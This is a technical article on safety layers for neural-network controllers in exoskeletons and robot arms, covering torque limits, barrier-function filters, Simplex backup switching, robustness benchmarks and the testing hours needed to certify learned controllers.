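Several simple parts stand between this network and the leg. The network produces a target angle 100 times a second, a filter smooths it, and a conventional control loop converts it into torque. The motors can produce at most 18 newton metres, which healthy hip muscles can easily overpower. If the wearer's range of hip movement differs by more than 50 per cent from that of the reference movement used in training, the controller sets the assistance to zero.

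The weak motor is the most dependable of these limits because it needs no sensor or software. The range-of-movement rule probably reacts too slowly to stop a single bad torque, since the range is known only after the leg has swung through it. Zero torque is a reasonable fallback for a healthy runner, but not for someone whose legs can't carry them. Luo and colleagues note that their controller is not directly suitable for people with impaired gait.

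Other researchers have built the limit into the network or its training. In *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (2026), You and Zhou trained networks for a hip and knee exoskeleton. The last layer limits every output to between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for 50 newton metres, so no input can produce a larger command. They tested the networks on recorded movements of nine people, not on people wearing the device. The commands stayed within the limit but were not always accurate. The knee torques were least accurate at 2 and 2.5 metres per second, at or beyond the edge of the training speeds, and a network trained on level ground gave too little torque on ramps.

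*Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning* (Chavarrías, Rodriguez-Cianca and Lanillos, 2025) describes a simulated knee exoskeleton for people whose muscles tighten involuntarily when stretched. The simulated motor could produce 100 newton metres, and the network was penalised during training whenever the torque on the knee exceeded 75. On average, the trained controller reduced the maximum torque by 10.6 per cent compared with a conventional one. But the penalty only affects what the network learns. It cannot block the trained network from commanding 90 newton metres in an unfamiliar situation, so the hard limit is still the motor's 100.

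Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, correct a network's output while their arm exoskeleton is running. The network controls the muscles of a simulated arm that copies the wearer's movements, and the torques in the simulated joints become the reference for the motors. They expected the network's variability and the simulated tendons to cause sharp spikes in this reference, and their recordings show such spikes. A second program therefore recalculates the torque, keeping it as close to the reference as possible while holding both the torque and its rate of change within fixed bounds.

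That program also uses an anomaly score from another neural network, which learned from healthy people what normal interaction looks like. When a wearer abruptly reversed the arm to imitate a collision, the score rose and the program reduced the torque. The non-learned bounds therefore work alongside a learned judgement of what counts as abnormal. Only five able-bodied people tested the complete system, so it is unclear how the score would respond to a patient's tremor or spasm.

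Devices without learned controllers can have torque caps too. *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks* (Zhang, Divekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hip exoskeleton whose motors can produce 25 newton metres of torque, capped at 22 for safety and to prevent overheating. Its controller calculates the torque from three virtual springs whose strength varies with hip speed. A computer fitted some of the parameters to recorded movements, and the researchers then adjusted them by hand with feedback from one user. They preferred this method partly because a neural network's output is hard to predict when a wearer's gait differs from the training data.

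### Clipping the command

The simplest safety layer is a clip, which replaces any command above a limit with the limit. If the limit is 20 newton metres and the network outputs 40, the motor receives 20. A clip needs no model of the leg or the network, and engineers can test it completely.

Limiting how fast the torque can change also reduces short spikes. Suppose the torque may change by at most 200 newton metres per second and the controller runs 100 times a second, so each command may differ from the last by at most 2 newton metres. If the network's output jumps from 5 to 40 newton metres for a single cycle, the motor's torque rises only to 7. But the same limit slows corrections. Removing a wrong torque of 20 newton metres takes a tenth of a second, and reversing it takes twice as long. A designer can let the torque fall faster than it rises, although a sudden loss of support can make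 the wearer stumble.

Clipping limits the size of a torque but not its timing. Zhang and colleagues increased the assistance until its peak reached the 22-newton-metre cap, so normal assistance requires the full permitted torque. The cap would also allow the same torque at the wrong moment. They warn that mistimed torque can increase the risk of falling, and their participants, who were 72 years old on average, wore a safety harness. The controller also reduces hip-extension torque when someone walks downhill or downstairs, but this depends on recognising the descent correctly.

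### The braking distance of a joint

A torque clip also can't keep a joint within its range, because a moving leg takes time to stop. Suppose a joint is moving towards its limit at a speed ω and the motor can slow it down at a rate a. Stopping takes ω/a seconds at an average speed of ω/2, so the joint travels ω²/2a before it comes to rest. It can stop in time only if this distance fits into the remaining room:

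h = θmax − θ − ω²/2a ≥ 0

- **h** is the room that would be left after full braking, in radians.
- **θmax** is the largest permitted angle.
- **θ** is the current angle.
- **ω** is the speed of the joint towards the limit, in radians per second.
- **a** is the deceleration that the motor can reliably produce, in radians per second squared.

If a joint has a limit of 1.2 radians (69 degrees), moves at 4 radians per second and decelerates at 50 radians per second squared, it needs 4² / (2 × 50), or 0.16 radians, to stop. The safety layer therefore has to start braking by 1.04 radians. A layer that started braking at 1.2 radians would let the joint overshoot by 9 degrees.

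If the braking command takes 20 milliseconds to have an effect, the joint travels another 4 × 0.02, or 0.08 radians. Braking must then begin by 0.96 radians. This assumes the speed stays constant during the delay. If the learned controller is still accelerating the joint at 50 radians per second squared, the speed rises to 5 radians per second and the joint needs 0.34 radians in total, not 0.24. The designer therefore has to assume the worst command that could still be in effect during the delay.

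The safe set consists of all combinations of angle and speed for which h is at least zero. From any of them, the joint can still stop in time.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a learned controller with a simpler backup that engineers can verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers safely on critical systems. A monitor decides which of the two controls the machine:

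1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what state the machine would be in at the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it switches to the backup.
4. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the monitor can switch back, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

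Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance because it checks the machine during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing and verification, neither of which can guarantee that a learned system will behave only as its engineers anticipated.

In the one-joint example, the backup is full braking, and the monitor switches to it just before h would become negative. Until then, the monitor does not restrict the learned controller. To avoid rapid switching between the two, the designer can require h to recover to, say, 0.1 before the learned controller takes over again. LOPER's staggered thresholds prevent unnecessary stops in a similar way.

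The learned controller's freedom depends on what engineers can prove about the backup. If they can only prove a deceleration of 25 radians per second squared, the braking distance at 4 radians per second doubles to 0.32 radians. The monitor then has to switch to the backup at 0.88 radians instead of 1.04, even if the real motor could brake twice as hard.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with several backup controllers. During operation, the system computes which states each backup can recover from under the current conditions and chooses among the backups. It kept a mobile robot safe from deliberately introduced faults and from a controller that had learned by imitation.

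When the wearer is standing, the backup controller may have to finish a step or lower them to the ground. Engineers have to prove that it can do so from every state in which the monitor might activate it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex leaves a command untouched until the last moment and then replaces it. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function such as h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero:

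dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ, in units of 1 per second, sets how late the filter may act. When the joint accelerates at a rate α, its angle grows at the rate ω and its braking distance at the rate ωα/a. So h changes at the rate −ω − ωα/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for α gives the largest acceleration the filter may allow:

α ≤ a(γh/ω − 1)

The table shows this rule's results at 4 radians per second with γ = 10. In each row, the learned controller commands an acceleration of 20 radians per second squared. Negative values mean braking.

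| Angle (rad) | h (rad) | Highest permitted acceleration (rad/s²) | Effect on the command of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 30 | Unchanged |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 5 | Reduced to 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | −32.5 | Replaced by braking at 32.5 |
| 1.04 | 0 | −50 | Replaced by full braking |

If the controller had already commanded enough braking, the filter would have changed nothing. With γ = 5, the filter would already brake the joint at 0.4 radians, at a rate of 10. With a very large γ, it would not brake until the joint was almost at the edge, and would then brake abruptly, much like Simplex.

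A machine with several joints needs a command for all of them at once. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to the barrier condition for every limit

Here u_L is the list of commands from the learned controller and u is the list that the motors receive. The expression ‖u − u_L‖² adds up the squared differences between them, so the solution is the permitted list of commands closest to u_L. Jäger and colleagues caution that such filters can chatter, with corrections switching rapidly back and forth. The wearer of an exoskeleton could feel this as vibration.

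### A filter for a walking exoskeleton

Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*, built a barrier-function filter for Wandercraft's self-balancing exoskeleton, Atalante, so that patients regaining muscle function could do part of the walking themselves. The filter lets the hip and knee of the swinging leg move freely within a narrow tube around their planned path, while the remaining joints follow the plan rigidly.

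The half-width of the tube ranges from 0.5 degrees, for nearly full control by the machine, to 7.5 degrees. For each of the two joints, the filter measures how far the angle has strayed:

h = 1 − (deviation / half-width)²

The value h is 1 on the planned path and 0 at the wall of the tube. The current h does not show whether a fast-moving leg is about to leave the tube, so the filter simulates the rest of the step with a backup controller pulling the joint back towards the planned path. It does this twice, with the wearer pushing as hard as possible in each direction. The barrier value is the lowest h in either simulation. The researchers set the wearer's maximum push by measuring how much torque people could produce.

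The filter then applies a fraction of the backup controller's torque. At medium widths, if we ignore a damping term, this fraction is close to (1 − h)³, where h is the barrier value. Suppose the half-width is 4 degrees and no predicted deviation is larger than the current one. At 2 degrees off the path, the filter applies 1.6 per cent of the torque, which the wearer would hardly notice. It applies 18 per cent at 3 degrees and the full torque at 4 degrees.

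With the exoskeleton hanging empty, the joint stayed inside the tube for 30 steps with every shape the researchers tried. Eight able-bodied people then walked in the exoskeleton with the tube's half-width set to 4 degrees. In the detailed recordings from one of them, the joints stayed inside the tube whether the person walked actively or let the machine do the work.

The filter kept each joint near its intended path but did not keep the whole exoskeleton balanced. As the researchers gave the wearer more freedom, the operator standing behind the exoskeleton had to help with balance. A deviation of a few degrees can be harmless to the knee but still put the foot down in the wrong place.

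The experiment also does not show that the filter can guard a learned controller. A neural network produced the planned path from the wearer's height and weight, the step length and other values, and the filter kept the leg close to that path. If the network had planned a bad step, the tube would have moved with it and guided the leg along the bad path. To guard against the network's errors, the designer would have to base the tube on a range of movement that someone had checked independently.

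### What the proof guarantees

If h is at least zero at the start and every command meets the barrier condition, the one-joint filter guarantees that h never becomes negative, so the joint never passes θmax. The proof does not depend on where the original command came from. If the network produced random numbers, the joint would still stay within its limit, although the walking would be useless. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, provided that the body and motors stay the same.

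But the proof depends on several conditions, and the next table shows what can happen when one of them fails. In the table, the limit is again 1.2 radians, the joint is moving at 4 radians per second, and the layer applies full braking at the last moment.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Enough braking power | A muscle spasm halves the deceleration | 0.16 rad (9°) |
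| True sensor readings | The angle sensor reads 0.1 rad too low | 0.10 rad (6°) |
| Correct model of the delay | Braking starts 20 ms later than assumed | 0.08 rad (5°), or 0.18 rad (10°) if the joint is still accelerating |
| Safe starting state | Someone switches the layer on when the joint is already at 1.1 rad | 0.06 rad (3°) |

A designer can allow for each of these errors if its size has a known bound. Gurriet and colleagues did this for the wearer's muscle torque, but their bound came from measurements on people, and a strong spasm or a kick against a doorstep could exceed it. They also treated each joint separately, although a swinging thigh pulls on the knee.

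The backup must also be safe for the whole person. Full braking keeps the knee within its range, but stopping the swinging leg in mid-step may make the wearer trip and fall, even when the filter works as its engineers proved it would.

The proof also does not cover a failure of the filter itself. The filter needs the same independence, reliable hardware and regular testing as any other safety function.

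### The cost of needless interventions

Allowing for every possible error makes a safety layer act more often than necessary. Suppose the designer of the joint limit assumes half the normal deceleration, a 20-millisecond delay and a sensor error of 0.1 radians. At 4 radians per second, the joint would travel 0.32 radians while braking and 0.08 during the delay. Adding the sensor error gives 0.5 radians, so braking has to begin at 0.7 radians. With normal deceleration, no delay and no sensor error, the joint could have continued safely to 1.04 radians. A normal step that passes 0.9 radians at this speed would trigger the layer every time.

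A needless intervention can itself make a wearer misstep, and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, as happened with the Therac-25.

Safety interventions can also make a learned controller fail at its task. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied this problem on robot arms controlled by diffusion policies. These are neural networks that learn from human demonstrations and turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. In simulations of three handling tasks with a ball moving across the table, the robot completed 91 per cent of its attempts without protection. A barrier-function filter that steered the arm around the ball reduced this to 4 per cent.

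The filter pushed the arm into positions that had never occurred in the demonstrations, where the network's next commands were often poor. Römer and colleagues therefore built a filter that slows or stops the arm without changing its path. A thousand times a second, it takes the next short stretch of movement, adds a complete stop at the end, and calculates every place the arm and the ball could reach in that time. The movement goes ahead only if they cannot meet; otherwise, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check.

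With this filter, the robot completed 69 per cent of attempts when it had to stop before any contact, and 72 per cent when the filter also allowed contact below an energy limit, a rule based on ISO/TS 15066. The researchers had also left speed out of the network's inputs, so that slowing down would not give it unfamiliar inputs. On a real arm working close to people, including one task in which it fed someone with a fork, this filter's advantage over filters that change the path was about half as large.

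The safety proof assumes that objects do not exceed a known speed and that measurement errors stay within known bounds. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which is usually true for an arm bolted to a table but not for a self-balancing exoskeleton mid-step.

### When the layer itself depends on learning

An exoskeleton's safety layer gets the angles and speeds it needs from joint sensors, but a robot that has to avoid objects must first find them, usually with another neural network. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a safety filter of this kind on a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

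At the start of each task, one network names the object to avoid and another finds it in the camera image. The program encloses the object in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five more. A barrier-function filter then keeps the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. The filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases.

The table compares the results with those of Römer and colleagues.

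| Filter | What the researchers measured | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: steering around the object | Completed tasks, simulation | 91% | 4% |
| Römer and colleagues: slowing on the planned path | Completed tasks, simulation | 91% | 69–72% |
| Agarwal: six ellipsoids | Collisions, simulation | 66% | 27% |
| Agarwal: six ellipsoids | Episodes with contact, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

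Agarwal's filter also raised the share of simulated tasks that the robot completed without a collision, from 29 to 50 per cent. A barrier filter therefore does not necessarily ruin a learned policy's performance, although the tasks and robots in the two papers differ too much to compare the results directly.

A collision rate of 27 per cent would be unacceptable for a safety function that protects people. Agarwal states that the real system does not meet the conditions of the proof and that the reduction in collisions is an experimental result. One reason the system does not meet the conditions is that the filter updates the object's position only every fifth control step, about every quarter of a second. Objects in the simulations moved at 5 centimetres per second and so covered little more than a centimetre between updates, whereas a hand moving at 1 metre per second would cover about 25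 centimetres.

Sometimes no command satisfies all the filter's constraints, for instance when the object is already too close. The current version then records the problem and executes the policy's original command, so the arm loses its protection when it may be closest to a collision. Levio's emergency stop, by contrast, fails safely, because a broken wire in its circuit cuts the power. A filter for machines that act on people needs a similarly safe response when its calculation fails.

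Shared perception can also create a common-cause failure. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides the filter with the policy network's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its output. This avoids a separate vision system, but if the policy fails to detect a hand, the filter may fail to detect it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that learned components often share design faults, so different algorithms or sensors offer better protection than a second copy of the same network.

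Some hazards are so hard to describe in a formula that researchers train the filter as well. One filter discussed in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. If such a filter learns only to sort situations into safe and unsafe, it may give little warning until failure is close, whereas the braking formula shows exactly how much room is left.

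A learned filter also loses the main advantage of the one-joint proof, which is that the proof holds for any controller. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) reports that learned barriers that haven't been formally verified often violate the barrier condition in some situations. How much this matters depends on the controller, because different controllers lead the machine into different situations. In a navigation task based on camera images, every learned barrier performed poorly with one of the controllers.

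Researchers can estimate a learned filter's errors from test data and add a safety margin to cover them. *CrossSafe* (2026) cites several methods that do this, but the resulting guarantees hold only with a certain probability and are limited by the tests behind them. For an exoskeleton's joint limits, a learned filter would add this uncertainty with little benefit, because a short formula already describes the hazard.

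### Harm from permitted commands

A series of commands can cause harm even if each one is within its limits. Suppose an arm exoskeleton always pushes with 5 newton metres in whichever direction the arm is moving. The torque is small, but each swing of 1 radian adds 5 joules of energy. If the wearer doesn't absorb it, the arm swings faster and faster.

Chen and colleagues guard against this with an energy tank, a running energy balance kept in software. The balance falls when the machine does work on the wearer and rises when the wearer does work on the machine. When the tank is empty, the controller stops following the commanded torque. With a balance of 10 joules, the pushing in this example would end after two swings. In a computer simulation of a single joint with a repeating torque command, the joint released energy in every cycle without the tank. The tank prevented this but made the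 joint somewhat less accurate.

The tank must still hold enough energy for useful work. Raising the centre of mass of a 4-kilogram arm by 30 centimetres takes about 12 joules, and a controller could release the same energy in a single hard push. Chen and colleagues also note that once the tank is empty, assistance returns only after the wearer has put energy back in. Someone with very weak arms might be unable to do that.

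Commands from different sources can also add up to more than the limit. If a therapist's program and a learned controller each apply 15 newton metres to the same joint, each command is within a 20-newton-metre limit, but the joint receives 30. The robot filter in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by checking the command after the system blends the user's input with the machine's.

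Other hazards depend on a combination of events. A metal tool can safely touch one terminal of a battery but causes a short circuit if it touches both. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies a filter for this situation and explains that barrier functions can express such combinations with maximum and minimum operators.

An exoskeleton has a similar hazard. A knee angle of 60 degrees is normal while the leg swings forward, but if both knees bend that far at once, a standing wearer drops towards the floor. Separate limits on each knee would allow it. A combined rule could use the larger of two values:

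h = max(h_left, h_right)

Each value is positive if that leg can carry the wearer's weight, so h stays positive as long as at least one leg can. The layer would then let one knee bend only while the other leg provides support. Applying this rule requires data on which foot is on the ground and how much weight it carries, so the proof now also depends on the foot sensors.

Even this rule would not keep the wearer balanced. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) shows why balance is difficult for a filter, using a four-legged robot that had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. Another, designed to get the robot to the far side, often did so but left it liable to fall on landing. The most successful filter had to plan for the crossing, the landing and the time afterwards.

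A person in the middle of a step is in a similar position, because finishing the step may be safest. To determine whether it is, a safety layer needs a model of the whole body and the ground, and it has to predict the movement until both feet are stable. Such a layer would be almost as complicated as the controller it guards, and much harder to verify than a limit on one joint.

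## Which assumptions about the controller fail when it is learned?

No simple safety layer can keep a walking exoskeleton balanced, so the wearer still depends on the controller for protection from some hazards. To decide how far to trust a controller, safety engineers normally list its possible failures, test a sample of inputs, try it under the conditions in which people will use it, approve one version, and add a safety layer whose errors should be unrelated to the controller's. These steps rely on assumptions that are roughly true of hand-written programs but often false of networks that learned from data.

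Most of the evidence comes from robot arms, because researchers have tested learned controllers on them far more often than on exoskeletons. These experiments usually count completed tasks, not injuries, so they measure how reliable a controller is and only indirectly how dangerous it is.

### Listing the failures in advance

The standard method for listing failures is failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers go through a machine part by part, write down how each part could fail and what would happen to the wearer, and plan a countermeasure. VariLeg's engineers drew up their list of more than 80 failures in much this way. Engineers can start from the risks that regulators and standards already name. Massardi and colleagues report that the FDA names nine risks of powered exoskeletons, including falls, burns and premature battery failure, and that the standard for medical rehabilitation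 robots adds misalignment and movement beyond a patient's preset limits.

Failure analysis works for a programmed gait because every part of the program has a known job. One table holds the knee angles and one routine reads the crutch button, so an engineer can ask what happens if either is wrong. A network with a million adjustable numbers can't be divided this way, because no single number controls the knee or detects a stumble. The analysis is left with one entry, "the output is wrong". The 2014 standard for personal care robots has a similarly broad clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions.

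In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy (learned robot controllers) to put a green ball in a basket, and ran them 1,340 times on a low-cost arm. In 282 runs the arm never started, a failure that would have been hard to predict from a list of parts. The motors followed their commands, but the commands kept the arm close to its starting position.

One type, called Diffusion Policy, failed to start in 106 of 110 runs. Its training recordings began with a few seconds before the human operator moved, and the network had apparently learned to stay at the starting position. Cowling cut out these idle seconds and retrained the policy, which then failed to start in 15 of 150 runs. Two other types trained on the same uncut recordings started in all 610 of their runs.

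An analyst might have listed "the arm does not move", but would probably have attributed it to a motor or cable fault and chosen a watchdog timer as the countermeasure. The timer would not have reacted, because commands kept arriving on time. If an exoskeleton's controller froze like this halfway through a step, the wearer would be left standing on one leg, and the machine would have no electrical fault to detect.

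Such lists improve with experience, but they still omit failures that no one has seen yet. Other researchers had already seen robots freeze after training on idle recordings, so an analyst who knows their work can add that failure. End stops and torque caps avoid this problem because their designers start from the injury they want to prevent. A knee can bend too far in only a few directions, and a metal end stop blocks the movement whatever produced the command. A tether also catches the wearer whether the fall began with a frozen network or a flat battery.

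### Small changes in the input

Engineers cannot test a controller with every possible sensor reading, so they test some readings and assume that the controller behaves similarly in between. For a simple control loop, they can prove this. Suppose a loop applies 2 newton metres of torque for every degree between the target angle and the measured angle. If engineers test it at intervals of 5 degrees, every reading is within 2.5 degrees of a tested one, so the torque is within 5 newton metres of a tested value.

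A programmed controller's output can also change suddenly. MCAS, for example, began to act when the wing's angle to the oncoming air crossed a threshold. But that threshold is written in the code, so engineers know where to test.

Engineers can calculate a similar bound for a neural network, but it is often too loose to help. If each of ten layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the bound for the whole network is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times that difference. The real network may amplify differences far less than this.

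Experiments suggest that robot policies do have this problem. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Researchers train a policy on about 50 human demonstrations of each task and usually test it in almost the same layout. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action policies, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. *ΔWAM* (2026) adds results for newer policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

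| Policy | No change | New wording | New lighting | Objects moved or added | Camera moved | New starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

The first three rows are from Fei and colleagues and the last is from *ΔWAM*. The newest policy, π0.5, is the most robust, and new lighting did not affect its score. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another recent policy, which completed 94.9 per cent of tasks under new lighting but 60.8 per cent from new starting poses.

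Even π0.5 has weaknesses that its scores in this table do not show. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that it completed 95.8 per cent of tasks with reworded instructions and 96.0 per cent with restyled objects, but only 20.8 per cent when objects had swapped places, a change that a person would find trivial. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy failed at all five tasks after a swap, both before and after further training by trial and error.

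Policies can also fail to react to changes that matter. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry on with the original task. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes the same reversion to the trained task. A spoken correction would therefore be a poor way to override a robot running such a policy. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), policies still made the grasping movement after researchers removed the object.

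Engineers therefore can't rely on their own sense of which situations are alike to choose test points, because a network may respond to those situations differently. But the scores don't show how much any single command changed. A moved camera alters the whole image, and a small error early in a task can grow. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that slight errors in motor calibration and short delays caused large failures later in the movement.

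Limits on the torque's size and rate of change don't need this assumption, because they act after the network has calculated its command. The one-joint barrier filter doesn't need it either, because its guarantee holds whatever the network commands.

### Testing and the conditions of use

A test covers the conditions of use if engineers can name the worst case and try it. For a torque limiter, the worst case is the rigid rod that stands in for the patient's limb. Nobody knows the worst case for a large network, so engineers have to try many conditions and hope these include the difficult ones.

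*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, some present from the start and others occurring during the task. Changes from the start reduced the average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, depending on the policy, and changes during the task reduced it by 17 to 33 points. A good score under normal conditions did not guarantee robustness. The policy FastWAM completed 97.8 per cent of unchanged tasks and π0.5 completed 93.3 per cent, but with changes during the task, π0.5 completed 73.8 per cent and FastWAM completed 70.1 per cent.

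Results under one condition also poorly predicted results under similar ones. LingBot-VA, the most robust policy overall to changes during the task, succeeded in 56.7 per cent of attempts when the object's destination was in a new position from the start, but in 29.2 per cent when the destination moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3 per cent of attempts when the change was present from the start and 60.8 per cent when it happened during the task.

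Changes also occur together in real use, for example when someone moves a cup in a dim room. With 42 kinds of change, there are 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, not counting differences in the strength of each change.

Real robots have the same problem. *RoboSnap* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on 30 real demonstrations of each of ten tasks, then replaced part of the training data with simulated demonstrations. The table shows the success rate on a real arm.

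| Change | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| New lighting | 26.3 | 37.3 |
| Object moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Camera moved | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 5.7 | 23.3 |

The simulated data helped most where the policy had been weakest. But the researchers knew which changes to prepare for, whereas an exoskeleton manufacturer has to guess what wearers will encounter.

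Learned exoskeleton controllers can become inaccurate in conditions they weren't trained for. When You and Zhou applied their level-ground controller to ramps, its errors grew sharply on 10-degree slopes, and they advise against using a controller trained for other conditions as a default. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) cites an earlier controller that mostly got the direction of torque right in unfamiliar activities. But in the most dynamic ones, its R² fell to 0.24, so its estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true torque.

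The gap between training and use can be widest for the patients who most need help. *Adaptive Control of Lower-Limb Assistive Exoskeleton for Rehabilitation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller that learned in simulation from healthy walking, with body dimensions that varied by at most 15 per cent. The paper cautions that this training may not cover the asymmetry of some stroke survivors.

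*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* proposes a monitor that compares incoming sensor data with the training data and stops the assistance when they differ too much. Like any fallback to zero torque, this suits only wearers who can stand unaided. A manufacturer can also restrict the device to tested conditions, as Wandercraft does by limiting Eve to level surfaces. The joint limits don't need this restriction because a knee bends too far at the same angle on a ramp as on a level floor, although the braking calculation has to allow for the heavier load on a ramp.

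### Three million hours

Even if a test covers every relevant condition, it may be far too short to reveal rare failures. If dangerous failures occur at random and at a constant average rate, the probability of seeing none is:

P = e^(−λT)

- **λ** is the number of dangerous failures per hour.
- **T** is the length of the test in hours.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a controller with rate λ would have at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing it without a failure. Setting P to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of performance level d, the test takes about three million failure-free hours, or some 340 years for a single device running day and night.

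| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One device, day and night | 1,000 devices, 1,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 30 years |

If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the three million hours become about 4.7 million.

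A programmed controller could not pass this test in a reasonable time either. But engineers can review its program for design errors, whereas they learn little from reading a neural network's numbers, so they have to rely much more on testing when the controller is learned.

A large fleet can accumulate the hours of use needed, as the last column shows, but people have to wear the devices before the evidence exists. Data from a thousand people walking on smooth clinic floors is also weak evidence about safety on gravel paths. The manufacturer also has to record every dangerous failure and every hour of use.

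Simulation is faster still. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran a robot simulator with up to 5,000 copies in parallel, which at normal speed would accumulate three million hours in 25 days. The paper also compared simulated and real success rates for 35 combinations of task and condition, using one policy on one type of arm. The simulated rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The simulation predicted the relative effect of each change better, with an average error of 12 percentage points.

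This accuracy is good enough to find weaknesses and compare policies, but not to show that a controller fails only once in a million hours. The simulator models only rigid objects and leaves out much of the complexity of friction, whereas an exoskeleton presses a padded cuff against soft skin. If a simulator omits a situation that causes one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of real use, the controller's dangerous failure rate is at least ten times the target, however many simulated hours it completes.

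A safety layer can make the test much shorter. If an independent layer stops 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the controller only needs to produce fewer than one dangerous command per 10,000 hours. Thirty devices could complete the necessary 30,000 hours of testing in a year. The layer has to be that effective against the errors this controller makes. Engineers can establish this more easily for a layer that enforces a joint limit than for one that prevents loss of balance.

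### Approval and later changes

An approval applies to the version that somebody examined. When programmers change how an exoskeleton climbs stairs, they can compare the old and new code and repeat the tests for everything that depends on the changed lines. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, and comparing the old and new weights doesn't show which movements will be different.

A learned controller's success rate can depend heavily on the training method. Cowling adapted π0.5 to the ball task in two ways, using the same demonstrations and number of training steps but changing which of the network's parameters the training could adjust. One version succeeded in 4 of 110 runs and the other in 130 of 200.

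Chance also affects how well a learned controller performs. Two Diffusion Policy models learned from the same 100 demonstrations and differed only in the random numbers used during training. One succeeded in 0 of 20 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

Updating a policy with more data may even make it worse. SmolVLA, another of the four types, succeeded in 21 of 40 runs after 50 demonstrations and in 14 of 40 after 100, mainly because the arm more often failed to start. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance. When Cowling tested the same model twice on the same ten ball positions, the two scores differed by two successes on average, so a manufacturer that checks an update with a short test could easily miss a serious decline.

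Manufacturers can avoid these surprises by freezing the network after approval, so that every copy contains the same numbers, as with a conventional program. But the wearer still changes. A patient who has regained some strength after two months walks differently, so the frozen network receives sensor readings that its approval tests may not have included.

A controller that keeps learning can follow the patient's progress, but it leaves no fixed version to approve. Regular updates to a whole fleet cause a similar problem. If a manufacturer updates a thousand exoskeletons every month, and each runs for a thousand hours a year, one version accumulates about 83,000 hours. Even with no failures, those hours rule out failure rates above 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds only to performance level a. Hours from earlier versions count only if the manufacturer can show that the new version behaves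 in the same way.

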